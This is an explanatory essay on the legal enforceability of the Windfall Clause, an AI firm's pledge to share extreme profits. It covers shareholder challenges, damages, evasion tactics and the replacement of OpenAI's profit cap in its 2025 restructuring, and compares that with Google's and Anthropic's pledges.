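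The best protection is to require the consent of someone the firm doesn't control. The parties could give several distributors separate claims, so that none could cancel what the firm owed the others. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest several trusts in different countries to guard against seizure by a government. This would also make it harder for the firm to win over every recipient. Named beneficiaries could have a veto too. American courts usually let the original parties change a beneficiary's rights until the beneficiary has agreed to them, relied on them or sued, so the contract should fix those rights at signing.

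The firm should also have no power to appoint or dismiss the distributor's directors. The parties should have to publish any amendment several months before it takes effect, so that an attorney general or a contract plaintiff has time to object. Another term should state that accepting a late or partial payment doesn't waive the rest. Otherwise a distributor that ignored small missed payments for ten years might have trouble demanding a large one.

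Making the contract impossible to change would be a mistake, however, because over several decades the World Bank might stop publishing the figures that the schedule uses, or governments might introduce a good global tax on the same profits. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that an independent body could decide, at the firm's request, whether a new tax should replace some or all of the obligation. That body could also approve other amendments. The firm would have a strong incentive to influence the body's members, so they would need to be as independent as the distributor's directors.

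### A shareholder who wants to stop the payment

Even if the firm is willing to pay, one of its shareholders might ask a court to forbid it. A court order to do something, or to stop doing it, is called an injunction. To get a permanent injunction in Delaware, a shareholder has to:

- win on the merits, by proving that the payment is legally wrong;
- show irreparable harm, meaning harm that money can't adequately repair;
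- persuade the judge that the balance of fairness favours an injunction.

The shareholder should lose on the merits if the directors acted properly when they signed, because the firm is then only paying a debt. The other parts of the test matter if the directors breached their duties by signing, for instance because they knew a windfall was close.

O'Keefe and colleagues point out that lost profits are easy to measure in money, which counts against a claim of irreparable harm. They concede that a threatened breach of directors' duties may automatically count as irreparable harm, but they found only one Delaware case, from 1964, that states this rule. The shareholder could also argue that money is no remedy if nobody can pay it. Directors couldn't personally repay $488 billion, and the distributor might already have spent it.

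O'Keefe and colleagues therefore rely mainly on fairness. They argue that a judge would not take away the contractual rights of an innocent distributor, and their main example is *In re El Paso*, a 2012 case about the sale of the energy company El Paso to its competitor Kinder Morgan. El Paso had promised not to look for other buyers. The judge thought El Paso's shareholders would probably prove wrongdoing and suffer irreparable harm, but he refused the injunction they wanted. It would have let El Paso look for a better offer and, if none appeared, forced Kinder Morgan to complete the purchase on terms it had never agreed to.

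Two differences weaken the comparison with El Paso. El Paso's shareholders wanted to hold Kinder Morgan to its side of the bargain while releasing El Paso from part of its own. A shareholder who challenged a Windfall Clause would only want the firm to keep its money, so the judge wouldn't have to force the distributor to do anything. Kinder Morgan was also buying a company, and courts have traditionally given strong protection to people who pay for something in good faith. A distributor that has given nothing can't claim that protection. Giving it real duties would make the contract valid and help with this problem too. The judge could also consider the harm to the people the money was meant to help, which would be enormous if the payments were blocked.

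*Revlon* shows when a court will override a contract. The cosmetics company's board was fighting a hostile takeover and signed a contract with a friendlier bidder, giving it an option to buy valuable parts of the business and a fee if their deal failed. The Court of Chancery blocked both. O'Keefe and colleagues explain that the judge didn't see the friendlier bidder as innocent, because it had worked with Revlon's board to shut out the hostile bidder.

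A distributor might look equally involved if it shared directors with the firm, or if it knew the board was signing away a windfall the board expected within a year or two. O'Keefe and colleagues think a court is "very unlikely" to block the payment. That seems right for an independent distributor that gives something in return and signs early, but it is too confident for one that the firm controls or one that signs when the windfall is expected soon.

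### Three years to object

The distributor's best defence may be that the shareholder has waited too long. Under the doctrine of laches, a judge can reject a claim if the claimant delayed unreasonably and the delay harmed the other side. Delaware judges usually treat three years as the limit for claims that directors breached their duties. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that the three years would start when the firm signs the Clause, even if it makes its first large payment decades later.

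They rely on a 1993 case in which a shareholder challenged a ten-year shipping contract about four years after the company signed it. He argued that each payment was a new wrong, but the judge disagreed because the company was only paying what it owed.

The Delaware Supreme Court reached a similar result in January 2026, in a case about the investment bank Moelis. In 2014 the bank had signed an agreement giving its founder, Ken Moelis, what HSF Kramer (2026) calls "sweeping approval rights over most company decisions". A shareholder sued nine years later, and a lower court struck down several of the terms. According to Hoggatt, Hoschander and Goudiss (2026), in *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Invalidation Of Stockholder Agreement*, the Supreme Court reversed because the shareholder had waited too long, and held that the agreement's continuing effects did not restart the time limit for suing.

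The Supreme Court distinguished void acts, which a company has no power to carry out, from voidable ones, which are within its power but which it didn't properly authorise. Delay can defeat a challenge only if the act is voidable. Delaware law expressly allows companies to give to charity, so an improperly approved Windfall Clause would probably be voidable.

A firm that signed in 2027 and published the terms would therefore probably be safe from this kind of challenge after 2030, even if it first owed a large payment in 2045. A firm that kept its promise secret would have less protection, because a judge could excuse shareholders for not objecting to something they didn't know about. Shareholders could also challenge an increase in the rates separately, because it would be a new decision.

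A failed early lawsuit might even help the distributor. In 1995 the Court of Chancery refused to undo a bank merger, partly because the buyer had completed it after an earlier ruling that the shareholder's claims would probably fail.

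## What a court could order if the firm broke or evaded the promise

Winning in court helps the distributor only if the judge makes the firm pay roughly what it promised. John Bridge, who was a law student when he wrote *England & Wales & Windfalls*, doubts that an English judge would. He thinks the contract would be valid but its remedies so weak that a well-advised firm would usually gain by breaking it. Bridge shelved the project in 2023 and recommended that an experienced barrister check his reasoning. His worry could matter outside England too, because other common law countries calculate damages in much the same way.

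### Why the remedies might be weak

The usual remedy for a broken contract is damages, a sum of money meant to put the injured side where it would have been if the other side had done what it promised. Under English law, the injured side can recover only losses that both sides knew, when they made the contract, were "not unlikely" to follow from a breach. If the loss depends on something that might never have happened, the judge estimates how likely it was, but treats the chance as zero if it is only "remote speculation".

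Both limits could hurt a distributor whose claim depends on profits that no company has ever earned. Bridge imagines a lawyer telling a judge that DeepMind is about to control more than 1% of world output, a claim that might sound outlandish until it came true. To prove it, the distributor would need the firm's technical records and internal messages, but people planning to break the contract could keep their conversations off the record.

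A judge can instead order specific performance, which means making the firm do what the contract says. But English judges have discretion over this remedy, and Bridge expects them to refuse it in three situations:

- the promise is a pure gift, even if the firm made it in a formal deed;
- damages would be adequate, which a judge may well think when the promise is to pay money;
- the order would force the firm to break a contract with an innocent third party, such as a company that has bought the technology in good faith.

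The first limit on damages is probably less serious than Bridge fears, because it mainly excludes knock-on losses, and losing the promised money is the most direct result of a breach. The second is more troubling. The firm's directors can safely sign the promise while a windfall is very unlikely, and the firm could later use that same unlikelihood to argue that the windfall is worth nothing in damages.

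### What the firm would save by breaking its promise

Economists call it efficient breach when a firm breaks a contract because the expected penalty is smaller than the cost of keeping it. The expected penalty is:

cost of breaking the promise = (chance of losing in court × likely award) + legal costs + lost reputation

Suppose that a windfall would leave the firm owing $500 billion, close to the $488 billion in the example for 2060. The firm thinks it has an 80% chance of losing in court and expects to spend $5 billion on the case. In the first row of the table, the windfall has arrived and the firm refuses to pay. In the other rows, the firm breaks the contract before any windfall. It privately puts the chance of a windfall at 40%, so keeping the promise would cost it $200 billion on average. The table ignores interest and lost reputation.

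| When the firm breaks the promise | Cost of keeping it | Chance of losing × award | Legal costs | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the windfall | $500 billion | $400 billion | $5 billion | $95 billion |
| Before, and the judge also estimates 40% | $200 billion | $160 billion | $5 billion | $35 billion |
| Before, and the judge estimates 5% | $200 billion | $20 billion | $5 billion | $175 billion |
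| Before, and the judge finds remote speculation | $200 billion | $0 | $5 billion | $195 billion |

Even a firm that will probably lose can gain by refusing to pay, because the court normally orders it to pay only what it owed anyway. In the first row, damage to its reputation would have to cost the firm more than $95 billion to deter it. That is possible for a firm that depends on its staff, customers and governments, and Bridge acknowledges that he left such costs out. If a clearer contract raised the firm's chance of losing to 95%, it would save only $20 billion by refusing.

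If a contract makes the firm pay extra for breaking it, English courts will strike out that term as a penalty when the burden is out of all proportion to the other side's legitimate interest. A contract can require reasonable interest on a late payment, but it probably can't double the debt.

### Before and after the windfall

Bridge's objections are much stronger for a breach before the windfall than for a refusal to pay after it. Once the year is over, the firm's audited accounts show its profits, and the contract's formula gives the amount due. The distributor is claiming a fixed debt, so the judge doesn't have to guess whether a windfall would have happened. It also doesn't matter much that specific performance may be unavailable, because an order to pay the debt gives the distributor what it was promised.

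Bridge accepts that a judge would be unlikely to doubt a windfall that had already occurred. But he sets aside suing for a debt because he thinks the payments would always be too speculative. That seems wrong for payments for a year that has already ended.

A Delaware dispute shows how differently a court can treat the two kinds of claim. In 2018 the drug company Alexion bought a smaller company, Syntimmune, for $400 million and promised the sellers up to $800 million more if a drug in development reached eight milestones. Lawyers call such later payments an earnout. In December 2021 Alexion decided to drop the drug. It also refused to pay for the first milestone, denying that the drug had reached it.

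In *Shareholder Representative Services LLC v. Alexion Pharmaceuticals, Inc.*, the judge, Zurn (2025), found that the drug had reached the first milestone, so Alexion owed the full $130 million for that breach. The second breach concerned the other seven payments, which came to $670 million, but nobody could know whether they would have come due. She multiplied each payment by the chance that it would have, adjusted for the delay, and awarded $180.9 million, or 27% of the $670 million.

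Zurn relied on a rule in the *Restatement*, the summary of American contract law. Under this rule, when a promise depends on an uncertain event, the injured side can recover what its conditional right was worth at the time of the breach. Her examples include a 1917 Texas case in which a railway delivered hogs too late for a competition, and their owner could recover what his chance of winning had been worth.

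If the judge estimates the odds correctly, a firm gains nothing on average from this kind of award except the chance of winning the case. Zurn had good evidence of the odds because Alexion's own estimates, made shortly before it dropped the drug, implied a 71.5% chance of the second milestone and about a 10% chance of the fifth. An AI firm's forecasts, including what it told investors, could be used against it in the same way. Anthropic was worth about $1.4 trillion when it went public, so a judge could hardly call very large AI profits a fantasy. But a profit of 1% of world output in a single year is a much bolder forecast than that price requires.

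American judges don't always give claimants the benefit of the doubt. In *SIGA Technologies, Inc. v. PharmAthene*, as summarized by Justia, the Delaware Court of Chancery first ruled out such damages, then reconsidered the evidence and awarded $113 million. In March 2026 the same court decided that the drug company Astellas owed none of a disputed $115 million, according to Pierson Ferdinand's *Court Of Chancery Rules Astellas Not Obligated To Pay $115 Million* (2026).

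Even a fixed debt can take years to collect. In *Shareholder Representative Services, LLC v. Alexion Pharmaceuticals, Inc.*, Alexion's first milestone payment fell due in October 2022, but Alexion and the sellers were still settling the final order in August 2026 (Zurn, 2026). They disagreed about how to calculate interest once the court had subtracted about $12 million that the sellers owed Alexion over defective drug supplies. A firm could make similar complaints about how a distributor had carried out its duties. But Zurn cites a rule that a company can't withhold a fixed debt because of a claim it hasn't yet proved, unless the contract lets it.

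Interest on late payments makes delay expensive, but not always enough to deter it. At 8% a year, a firm that held back $500 billion would owe another $40 billion for each year of delay. It would still profit from the delay if it could earn 15% a year by investing the money in new data centres.

If a firm announces before the windfall that it won't pay, the distributor can usually wait and sue once the debt exists. The greater danger is that the firm will by then have arranged its affairs so that it never owes anything.

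### Repairs to the contract

Bridge first proposes letting a panel of experts, rather than a judge, decide how likely a windfall was and how much the distributor has lost. English courts rarely overturn such a decision. But the firm would want AI sceptics on the panel, and experts disagree so much about the future of AI that the award could depend mostly on who the panellists were. The firm would also know more about its own technology than the panel did, so it could break the contract whenever it thought the panel's estimate was too low.

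Regular access to the firm's internal forecasts would reduce that advantage, if the firm agreed to provide it. The parties could also agree in advance how the panel should calculate the loss. Similarly, *Calculating Earnout Damages* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2025) advises companies negotiating earnouts to design the payments with a probability-weighted award in mind.

The contract could also include a term in which both sides agree that a windfall is not remote speculation, to stop the firm from arguing otherwise in court. Bridge thinks an English court would more likely than not refuse to enforce it. The term could make the firm liable for billions of pounds over profits that might never have arrived, and a judge might regard that as a penalty. The distributor could reply that the term only lets the judge estimate the real loss and doesn't set a sum. English judges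 also tend to presume that well-advised parties of similar bargaining power can judge their own interests.

The term would also make the contract harder for directors to defend to their shareholders, because they need to be able to say that the promise costs little when a windfall is unlikely. A windfall can be both unlikely and realistic, since a 1% chance is small but not negligible. The contract should therefore give the probability as a number, which would be more useful than a vague assurance that a windfall is realistic, though a number chosen at signing could be far too low 20 years later.

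The parties could also name specific performance as the main remedy. Bridge doubts that English judges would treat such a term as binding, but he would include it anyway because it might discourage the firm from testing it.

Paying in shares is probably the best fix. English courts often order a company to hand over shares that the other side can't buy elsewhere, because money is a poor substitute for them. Shares in a listed company are easy to buy, so the contract would need to create a special class of shares. Under the default rules in England, creating one requires 75% of the shareholders' votes.

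Convertible bonds that the firm handed over at signing could be better still. If investors could trade them, a court could use their price as independent evidence of what the distributor had lost. But neither shares nor bonds would be worth much if the firm had moved its best technology to another company.

### Ways around the promise

A firm might shift its profits to a company in the same group that never signed. O'Keefe and colleagues would prevent this by binding the parent company and counting the profits of all its subsidiaries, wherever they earn them. This could work better than some taxes have. American companies could long put off paying tax on foreign profits until they brought the money home, but the Clause could be written without that delay.

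Paying large dividends first wouldn't reduce the firm's debt either, because the Clause counts profits before dividends. In Delaware, a company can pay dividends only out of its surplus, which must account for its debts. Bridge is not worried about this loophole in England.

Selling the technology to a company that never signed is much harder to prevent. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that the sale would make no financial sense. Suppose the technology is worth $3 trillion to the firm, and the Clause takes two thirds, leaving $1 trillion for the shareholders. If the firm sells the technology for $2.4 trillion, the price also counts as profit, so the distributor gets $1.6 trillion and the shareholders only $800 billion. The shareholders gain only if the buyer pays more than $3 trillion, and then the distributor gains too.

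This works if the price reflects what the technology is worth. Bridge gives an example, suggested by O'Keefe, of a sale in which it doesn't. A large shareholder believes that one part of the firm has an 80% chance of producing a windfall, but few other people know. The shareholder pushes the firm to sell that part to a company that hasn't made the promise. The buyer pays with its own shares, which the firm passes on to its shareholders, so they still own much of the technology through the buyer.

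The saving could be large. Suppose world output is $120 trillion and the buyer pays with shares worth $500 billion. Under the illustrative schedule, the signatory would owe 1% of the $380 billion above the threshold, or $3.8 billion, even if the whole price counted as profit. If the buyer later earned $2.4 trillion a year, it would owe nothing, whereas the signatory would have owed about $251 billion a year on the same profits.

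To get a court to undo the sale, the distributor would have to prove that the technology was worth enough at the time to trigger the Clause, that the firm broke the contract deliberately or carelessly, and that the buyer acted in bad faith. English courts will disregard a sham company that exists only to avoid an obligation. They can also reverse some sales meant to cheat creditors, but only if the price was far too low, and they protect later buyers who acted honestly.

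Under American law, every contract includes a duty to perform it in good faith, which O'Keefe and colleagues mention as one defence against this sort of manoeuvre. A 2026 ruling against Johnson & Johnson shows that this duty offers less protection than it seems to.

In 2019 Johnson & Johnson agreed to buy Auris, a maker of surgical robots, for $3.4 billion, plus up to $2.35 billion if the robots reached certain milestones. It paid none of the extra money. *Delaware Supreme Court's Earnout Decision Reinforces Primacy of Contract* (Holmes, Halper and colleagues, 2026) explains that the company had promised to work as hard on the robots as on its own priority devices. Instead it made an Auris robot compete with one of its own, then merged the two projects and treated the Auris robot largely as a source of parts. The Delaware Supreme Court upheld most of the damages because the contract stated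 how much effort the company had to make.

The Delaware Supreme Court reversed the part of the award that rested on good faith. The contract tied one payment to a particular kind of approval from the US Food and Drug Administration, which then required a different kind. The lower court had treated the two as equivalent, but the Supreme Court disagreed because the parties could have foreseen the change and written a term to cover it. The reversal cut about $300 million from the award, according to Quinn Emanuel's *Delaware Supreme Court Applies Plain Language of Merger Agreement* (2026).

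A sale to a company not bound by the promise is just as foreseeable, since O'Keefe and colleagues discussed it in print in 2020. A Delaware judge would probably ask why the contract didn't forbid it. English judges may be even less helpful. Bridge found that the English Court of Appeal had considered a written good-faith term only once in the previous decade and had read it very narrowly. He advises English firms to look for a more suitable foreign law for their contracts, and other firms not to choose English law.

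The contract should therefore name the forbidden acts. Bridge suggests requiring the firm to warn the distributor before transferring technology in return for shares, so that the distributor has time to ask a court to stop the deal. A stricter term would forbid the firm from selling its most capable systems, or licensing them exclusively, unless the buyer also signed the Clause. If the firm published this term, a buyer would struggle to claim ignorance of it. Firms would dislike the restriction, but they could still sell ordinary access to their models.

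Alexion's contract also had a broader ban on actions taken mainly to avoid a milestone. A similar term would help against tricks that nobody had thought of, though a firm could nearly always give a business reason for what it did. No contract is likely to stop a firm's best researchers from leaving to start a company that the promise doesn't bind, with the same investors.

### A firm that could outmatch the courts

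The final judgment against Johnson & Johnson was about $811 million, which Selendy Gay (2026), the law firm that won the case, calls the largest earnout award in Delaware's history. A debt of $488 billion would be about 600 times as large. The AI firm that owed it might also have more money and better AI than any opponent a court has ever faced.

The firm's greater wealth probably wouldn't decide the case by itself. A firm could spend $5 billion on lawyers to avoid paying $500 billion. A small charity acting as the distributor couldn't match that from its own funds, but it could offer its lawyers 1% of whatever they recovered, or up to $5 billion. In the 1990s many American states hired private lawyers on similar terms to sue the tobacco companies, which agreed in 1998 to pay $206 billion over 25 years. Extra spending also helps less once both sides have excellent lawyers, especially if the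 contract is clear.

Better AI might give the firm a bigger advantage in court. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest giving the distributor access to any system that would help the firm there. But the distributor would need the system just when the firm had the most reason to withhold it or supply a weaker version. The contract could instead provide money for the distributor to buy AI from one of the firm's competitors, if any of them had something comparable.

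O'Keefe and colleagues also recommend choosing courts with wide reach and reliable means of enforcement. A judgment is useful only where officials are willing to seize the firm's bank accounts or data centres. A government might hesitate to allow such seizures if hospitals and armed forces depended on the firm's systems.

A tax authority would do better against a firm that only wanted to save money. It can demand records without first suing and fine the firm on top of the debt. In the first row of the table, a 25% fine would raise the expected award from $400 billion to $500 billion, so refusing to pay would no longer save anything. The government would also be collecting its own money, whereas a court enforcing a Windfall Clause might be asking its country's officials to confront their most important company for the benefit of foreigners.

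The tax authority's advantage would be much smaller against a firm that could bribe or frighten officials. The firm could press legislators to repeal the tax or ministers to settle for less. Legislators would find it more awkward to cancel a contract the firm had signed voluntarily, especially if the distributor could sue in several countries. Under a tax or a contract, the firm would have some reason to obey the courts, because a company that earns trillions of dollars from its customers relies on courts to make them pay.

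## What became of the profit-sharing promises AI companies have made

A company may be able to escape a costly promise without breaking it, by negotiating a replacement. OpenAI did this in 2025 with its limit on investors' returns, the closest thing to a Windfall Clause that any AI company has adopted. The limit lasted six years and ended before the company had made a profit.

### How OpenAI's cap worked

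OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit whose mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. By 2019 its leaders expected to need billions of dollars for computing and staff, so they set up a for-profit company under the nonprofit's control and let outsiders invest in it. OpenAI (2019) announced that investors and employees could earn only a limited return and that everything above the limit would belong to the nonprofit. First-round investors could receive up to 100 times what they put in.

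OpenAI negotiated the cap on returns separately with each investor before taking the money, and expected to offer lower multiples in later rounds. Microsoft was not part of the first round, according to Fortune (2019), so that round's cap of 100 times the investment did not necessarily apply to OpenAI's largest backer.

The paperwork that OpenAI's investors and employees signed opened with a warning that the company's duty to its charter, a published statement of principles, came before their returns, even if they lost their whole stake. Only a minority of the nonprofit's directors could hold a financial interest in the company. Those who did could not vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission, including how much to pay investors.

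On paper, OpenAI's arrangement was much more generous than the illustrative Windfall Clause, since it gave the nonprofit every dollar above the cap. It was also fairer to shareholders, because each investor agreed to the limit before investing. But the nonprofit that would receive the excess profits also controlled the company that would owe them, so the same directors could agree to a change on behalf of both. OpenAI had left room for such a change in its 2019 announcement, where it warned that "we may update our implementation as the world changes".

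### Why the cap did not last

OpenAI may have begun to loosen the cap well before dropping it. *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"* cites 2023 press reports that the limit would rise by 20% a year from 2025, which OpenAI had not acknowledged. At that rate, a cap of 100 times would become about 620 times after ten years and more than 3,800 times after twenty. Very few companies grow fast enough for long enough to reach such a limit.

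OpenAI's need for more money created the stronger pressure. SoftBank approved a $22.5 billion investment on condition that OpenAI finish restructuring, according to SiliconANGLE's *Newly completed OpenAI restructuring gives Microsoft $135B stake* (2025). Obsolete's *Four Predictions About OpenAI's Plans To Retain Nonprofit Control* notes that investors in two recent rounds could reportedly demand back $26.6 billion, plus interest, if the company missed deadlines for removing the nonprofit's controls. Microsoft also had to agree. It had invested more than $13 billion and reportedly had a claim to about 49% of the profits, according to The Decoder.

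Sam Altman said publicly that the cap had made sense when a single company seemed likely to dominate artificial general intelligence, but that it no longer made sense. Competition does make a hundredfold return less likely. But if investors thought such returns were out of reach, the cap would have cost them almost nothing, and they would have had little reason to insist on removing it. Some may have wanted ordinary shares that they could easily value and sell. For the earliest investors, though, the cap was no longer remote. OpenAI was worth about $500 billion in October 2025, so anyone who had invested at a valuation below $5 billion would already have made 100 times their money on paper, ignoring dilution.

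Later fundraising is a serious problem for the argument that firms should sign profit-sharing agreements while the promise costs them little. An AI developer may have to raise money many times between signing and earning a windfall. At each round, new investors can refuse to invest until the company renegotiates the agreement, and the company needs their money immediately, while the public would not be owed anything for years.

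### What the nonprofit received instead

OpenAI completed the restructuring on 28 October 2025. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, and the business became a public benefit corporation. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the foundation received a 26% stake, then worth about $130 billion. Microsoft held roughly 27%, and employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. All of them now own ordinary stock with no limit on its returns.

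The foundation also received a warrant, a right to buy shares in the future at a set price. It pays off only if OpenAI's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. As a made-up example, suppose the warrant covers 100 million shares at a set price of $10. If the shares are worth $20 after the 15 years, the foundation gains $10 on each, or $1 billion, which it could take as 50 million shares. If they are worth $9, it gains nothing.

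OpenAI did not disclose how many shares the nonprofit's warrant covers, according to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), written by a former OpenAI employee and three other critics of the plan. Based on a 2023 news report, the statement estimates that the nonprofit previously held a stake of about 2%, plus the right to all profits above the caps. The nonprofit thus gave up that right in exchange for a much larger share of profits below the caps.

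### Comparing the cap with the shares

A simplified example shows what was at stake in this trade. Suppose that investors put $10 billion into a company under a 100-fold cap and that the nonprofit owns nothing except the right to the excess. The investors keep the first $1 trillion that the company ever pays out, and the nonprofit gets the rest. If the nonprofit instead owns 26% of the shares, it gets 26 cents of every dollar from the start. The two arrangements are worth the same when:

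0.26 × total payout = total payout − $1 trillion

This gives a total payout of about $1.35 trillion.

| Total paid to all owners | Nonprofit's part under the cap | Nonprofit's part with 26% of the shares |
|---|---|---|
| $0.5 trillion | $0 | $130 billion |
| $1 trillion | $0 | $260 billion |
| $1.35 trillion | $350 billion | $350 billion |
| $2 trillion | $1 trillion | $520 billion |
| $10 trillion | $9 trillion | $2.6 trillion |

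The nonprofit gets more from the shares if the company becomes one of the most successful in history without earning a windfall, but more from the cap if it earns the kind of windfall that the Windfall Clause is meant for. At present levels of world output, such a windfall is at least $1.2 trillion a year, so the company could pass the break-even point in about two years.

Even a small chance of extreme profits can make the cap more valuable on average. If the company will pay out either $1 trillion or $10 trillion, the cap is worth more whenever the chance of the larger sum is above about 4%. The average also doesn't reflect when the public would most need the money. If AI did most paid work, a $9 trillion payment could replace a great many lost wages, whereas the extra $260 billion in the more ordinary case would come when most people still had jobs.

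The best argument for the shares is that they are worth something now. In *Built to benefit everyone*, Taylor (2025), the chair of OpenAI's board, wrote that the nonprofit now had "a direct path to major resources before AGI arrives". A charity that owns shares can sell some and spend the proceeds on preparing for the disruption, while a charity with a right to above-cap profits must wait until investors have been paid everything they are owed. Ordinary shares also avoid the problem with Bostrom's ceiling, since investors still have a reason to want further profits.

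The break-even point could be much lower or higher, depending on the actual caps. If they had averaged 20 times instead of 100, investors in the example would keep only the first $200 billion, and the break-even point would be about $270 billion. If a 100-fold cap had risen by 20% a year for ten years, investors would keep about $6.2 trillion, and the break-even point would be about $8.4 trillion. Not For Private Gain notes that outsiders can't fully judge the exchange while OpenAI keeps the terms of the caps and the warrant private. It concludes that the public lost unless the new stake and warrant together are worth about as much as what the nonprofit gave up, which seems the right test.

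The warrant restores part of the foundation's share of extremely large profits, but it would have to be enormous to match a fixed 100-fold cap. If it raised the foundation's stake from 26% to 36%, the foundation would receive $3.6 trillion of a $10 trillion payout, far below the $9 trillion it would receive under the cap. Because the warrant depends on the share price rising tenfold within 15 years, it would also give the foundation a financial reason to favour speed when caution might be better for the public.

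Even so, the foundation's 26% is more than the illustrative Windfall Clause would take from most windfalls, since the clause's schedule comes to about 10% of profits in the main examples. The foundation's remaining promise is still fairly generous, though far less so than the one it gave up.

### Who could object to the change

The right to the excess profits belonged to the nonprofit, so its board had to approve the exchange, which it did unanimously after consulting independent financial advisers. But seven of the nonprofit's eight directors, including Altman, who ran the business, also took seats on the business's board.

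Nobody consulted the eventual beneficiaries of OpenAI's nonprofit about the company's recapitalization. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) identifies them as "all of humanity". In Delaware, the state attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries. Kathy Jennings, who holds that office, opened a review in October 2024 and hired outside lawyers and the investment bank Moelis to examine the plan. Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, carried out his own review.

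Other people had no vote on the outcome and could only try to persuade these officials. In April 2025 a group of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations petitioned Bonta to protect OpenAI's charitable assets. OpenAI's lawyers replied in *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) that the petition advanced "serious misconceptions" about the company's charitable focus.

The plan improved during the reviews. In December 2024 OpenAI had proposed a separate nonprofit with no control over the business. Press reports the following month put the nonprofit's stake at about $30 billion, which Not For Private Gain estimates was 9% to 19% of the company. The final version gave it 26%, the warrant and the power to appoint the company's directors. It is hard to know how much of the increase came from official pressure, but fair financial treatment of the nonprofit was one of Jennings's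 aims.

The two attorneys general also imposed conditions on how OpenAI is run:

- Only the foundation can appoint the company's directors, and it can also remove them.
- On questions of safety and security, directors may consider only the mission and must ignore shareholders' financial interests.
- A committee of the foundation can stop the company from releasing a model.
- OpenAI must warn the attorneys general before major changes in its governance.

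The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) is a contract that OpenAI signed. A San Francisco court will settle any dispute about it, and it ends only if both sides agree in writing. OpenAI doesn't choose California's attorney general, so it would probably find this agreement much harder to renegotiate than its profit cap.

However, the agreement protects the foundation's control of OpenAI better than its financial interest. OpenAI needs the foundation's written approval to change the company's mission or sell the business, and must give Bonta's office 21 days' notice before the foundation consents to a change of control. But the agreement doesn't guarantee the foundation a particular percentage of the company or require it to spend a particular amount. Bonta accepted the exchange on the basis that it was "fair or reasonable from a financial point of view" to the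 nonprofit. He also obtained a commitment, mainly useful to Californians, to keep both headquarters in the state.

Critics disagree about how much the nonprofit's control is worth. Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that it was "illusory", because he saw no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the business. Not For Private Gain calls the outcome a substantial improvement on the original proposal, but warns that people who sit on both boards may put the company first. The other shareholders can also remove up to a third of the company's directors in any 12 months with a two-thirds vote.

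The two attorneys general probably made the exchange better for the public. They could influence it because the recipient of the money was a charity under state supervision. A profit-sharing contract whose recipient no official supervised would have lacked this protection.

### Musk's lawsuit

Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI failed because he sued too late, and the dispute over timing was partly about the profit caps. OpenAI argued that he should have sued much earlier, since he had stopped donating directly in 2017 and the for-profit had existed since 2019. Musk replied that the breach was complete, or at least became known to him, only when Microsoft invested $10 billion in 2023. He said that deal removed the profit caps, two years before OpenAI announced that it was dropping them. The Daily Journal reports that Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers twice refused to rule for OpenAI on this point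 before trial because the two sides disagreed about the facts.

After three weeks of testimony, the nine jurors unanimously sided with OpenAI in less than two hours. Their verdict was only advisory (Michigan Public, 2026), so the judge had to make the final decision. The jurors also found in favour of Microsoft, which Musk had accused of helping OpenAI break its promise. Fortune reported that Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal.

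The case shows how difficult it is to time a lawsuit over a promise that a company weakens gradually. It may be hard to prove that anyone has lost anything at the first sign of trouble, and the deadline to sue may pass before the harm is clear. A Windfall Clause would be easier to enforce in this respect because it would state when each payment was due, and a missed payment usually starts its own time limit.

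### What the foundation owns and spends

The foundation started 2025 with about $14 million and ended it with about $167 billion, which made it the largest charity in the United States by estimated assets. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) quotes a New York Times report on the foundation's tax filing, which divides the total into $140.2 billion of shares and $26.8 billion of rights to further shares. Those rights are presumably the warrant, which would then have made up about 16% of the foundation's wealth.

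The foundation's stake in OpenAI has probably fallen since then. In March 2026 OpenAI announced $122 billion of new funding, and investors valued the company at $730 billion before that money, according to Peterson. If the foundation owned 26% beforehand and bought none of the new shares, its stake would fall to about 22%. That stake would be worth about $190 billion, so the foundation would still be considerably richer.

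The OpenAI foundation has spent very little of its wealth. In 2025 it awarded about $41 million to more than 200 organisations, roughly $1 for every $4,000 it held at the end of the year. It had owned the new shares for only two months by then, and its giving has since increased. TMTPost's *OpenAI非营利基金会资产达1670亿美元，成为美国资产规模最大的慈善机构* reported in December 2026 that the foundation had approved $1 billion of grants in the previous eight months and had paid out several hundred million dollars.

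That is 4% of the $25 billion the foundation committed in October 2025 without a schedule for spending it. American law generally requires private foundations to distribute about 5% of their investment assets each year. For the OpenAI Foundation that would be more than $8 billion, but it is not legally a private foundation. OpenAI is not yet profitable, however, so under the old cap the nonprofit would probably have received no excess profits by now. The public has lost part of its claim on large profits that might come much later, and in return has begun to receive modest sums.

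### Google's 1% and Anthropic's pledges

Google made a much looser promise when it first sold shares to the public in 2004. In a letter to investors, its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, wrote that they intended to give a new foundation employees' time and about 1% of the company's equity and profits "in some form". Investors could read this before buying shares, so they had little reason to complain later. But an intention to give "in some form" creates no debt, so no charity could have sued for the money. Google went on to do much of its giving through Google.org, a part of the company, so it could decide for itself what counted as keeping its word. One percent of the 2024 profits of Alphabet, Google's parent company, would be about $1 billion.

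Anthropic's founders have made larger promises about their own money. Dario Amodei wrote in January 2026 that all the co-founders had pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. He added that employees had pledged shares worth billions of dollars and that the company would match their donations. A 1% stake in Anthropic was worth about $14 billion when the company went public, so an 80% pledge by a founder with that stake would come to about $11 billion.

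These personal pledges avoid the objection that a company is giving away its shareholders' money, because the founders are giving away their own. Anthropic's other shareholders, including pension funds, pay nothing and keep their full stakes. The company's matching donations are different, because all its shareholders bear the cost.

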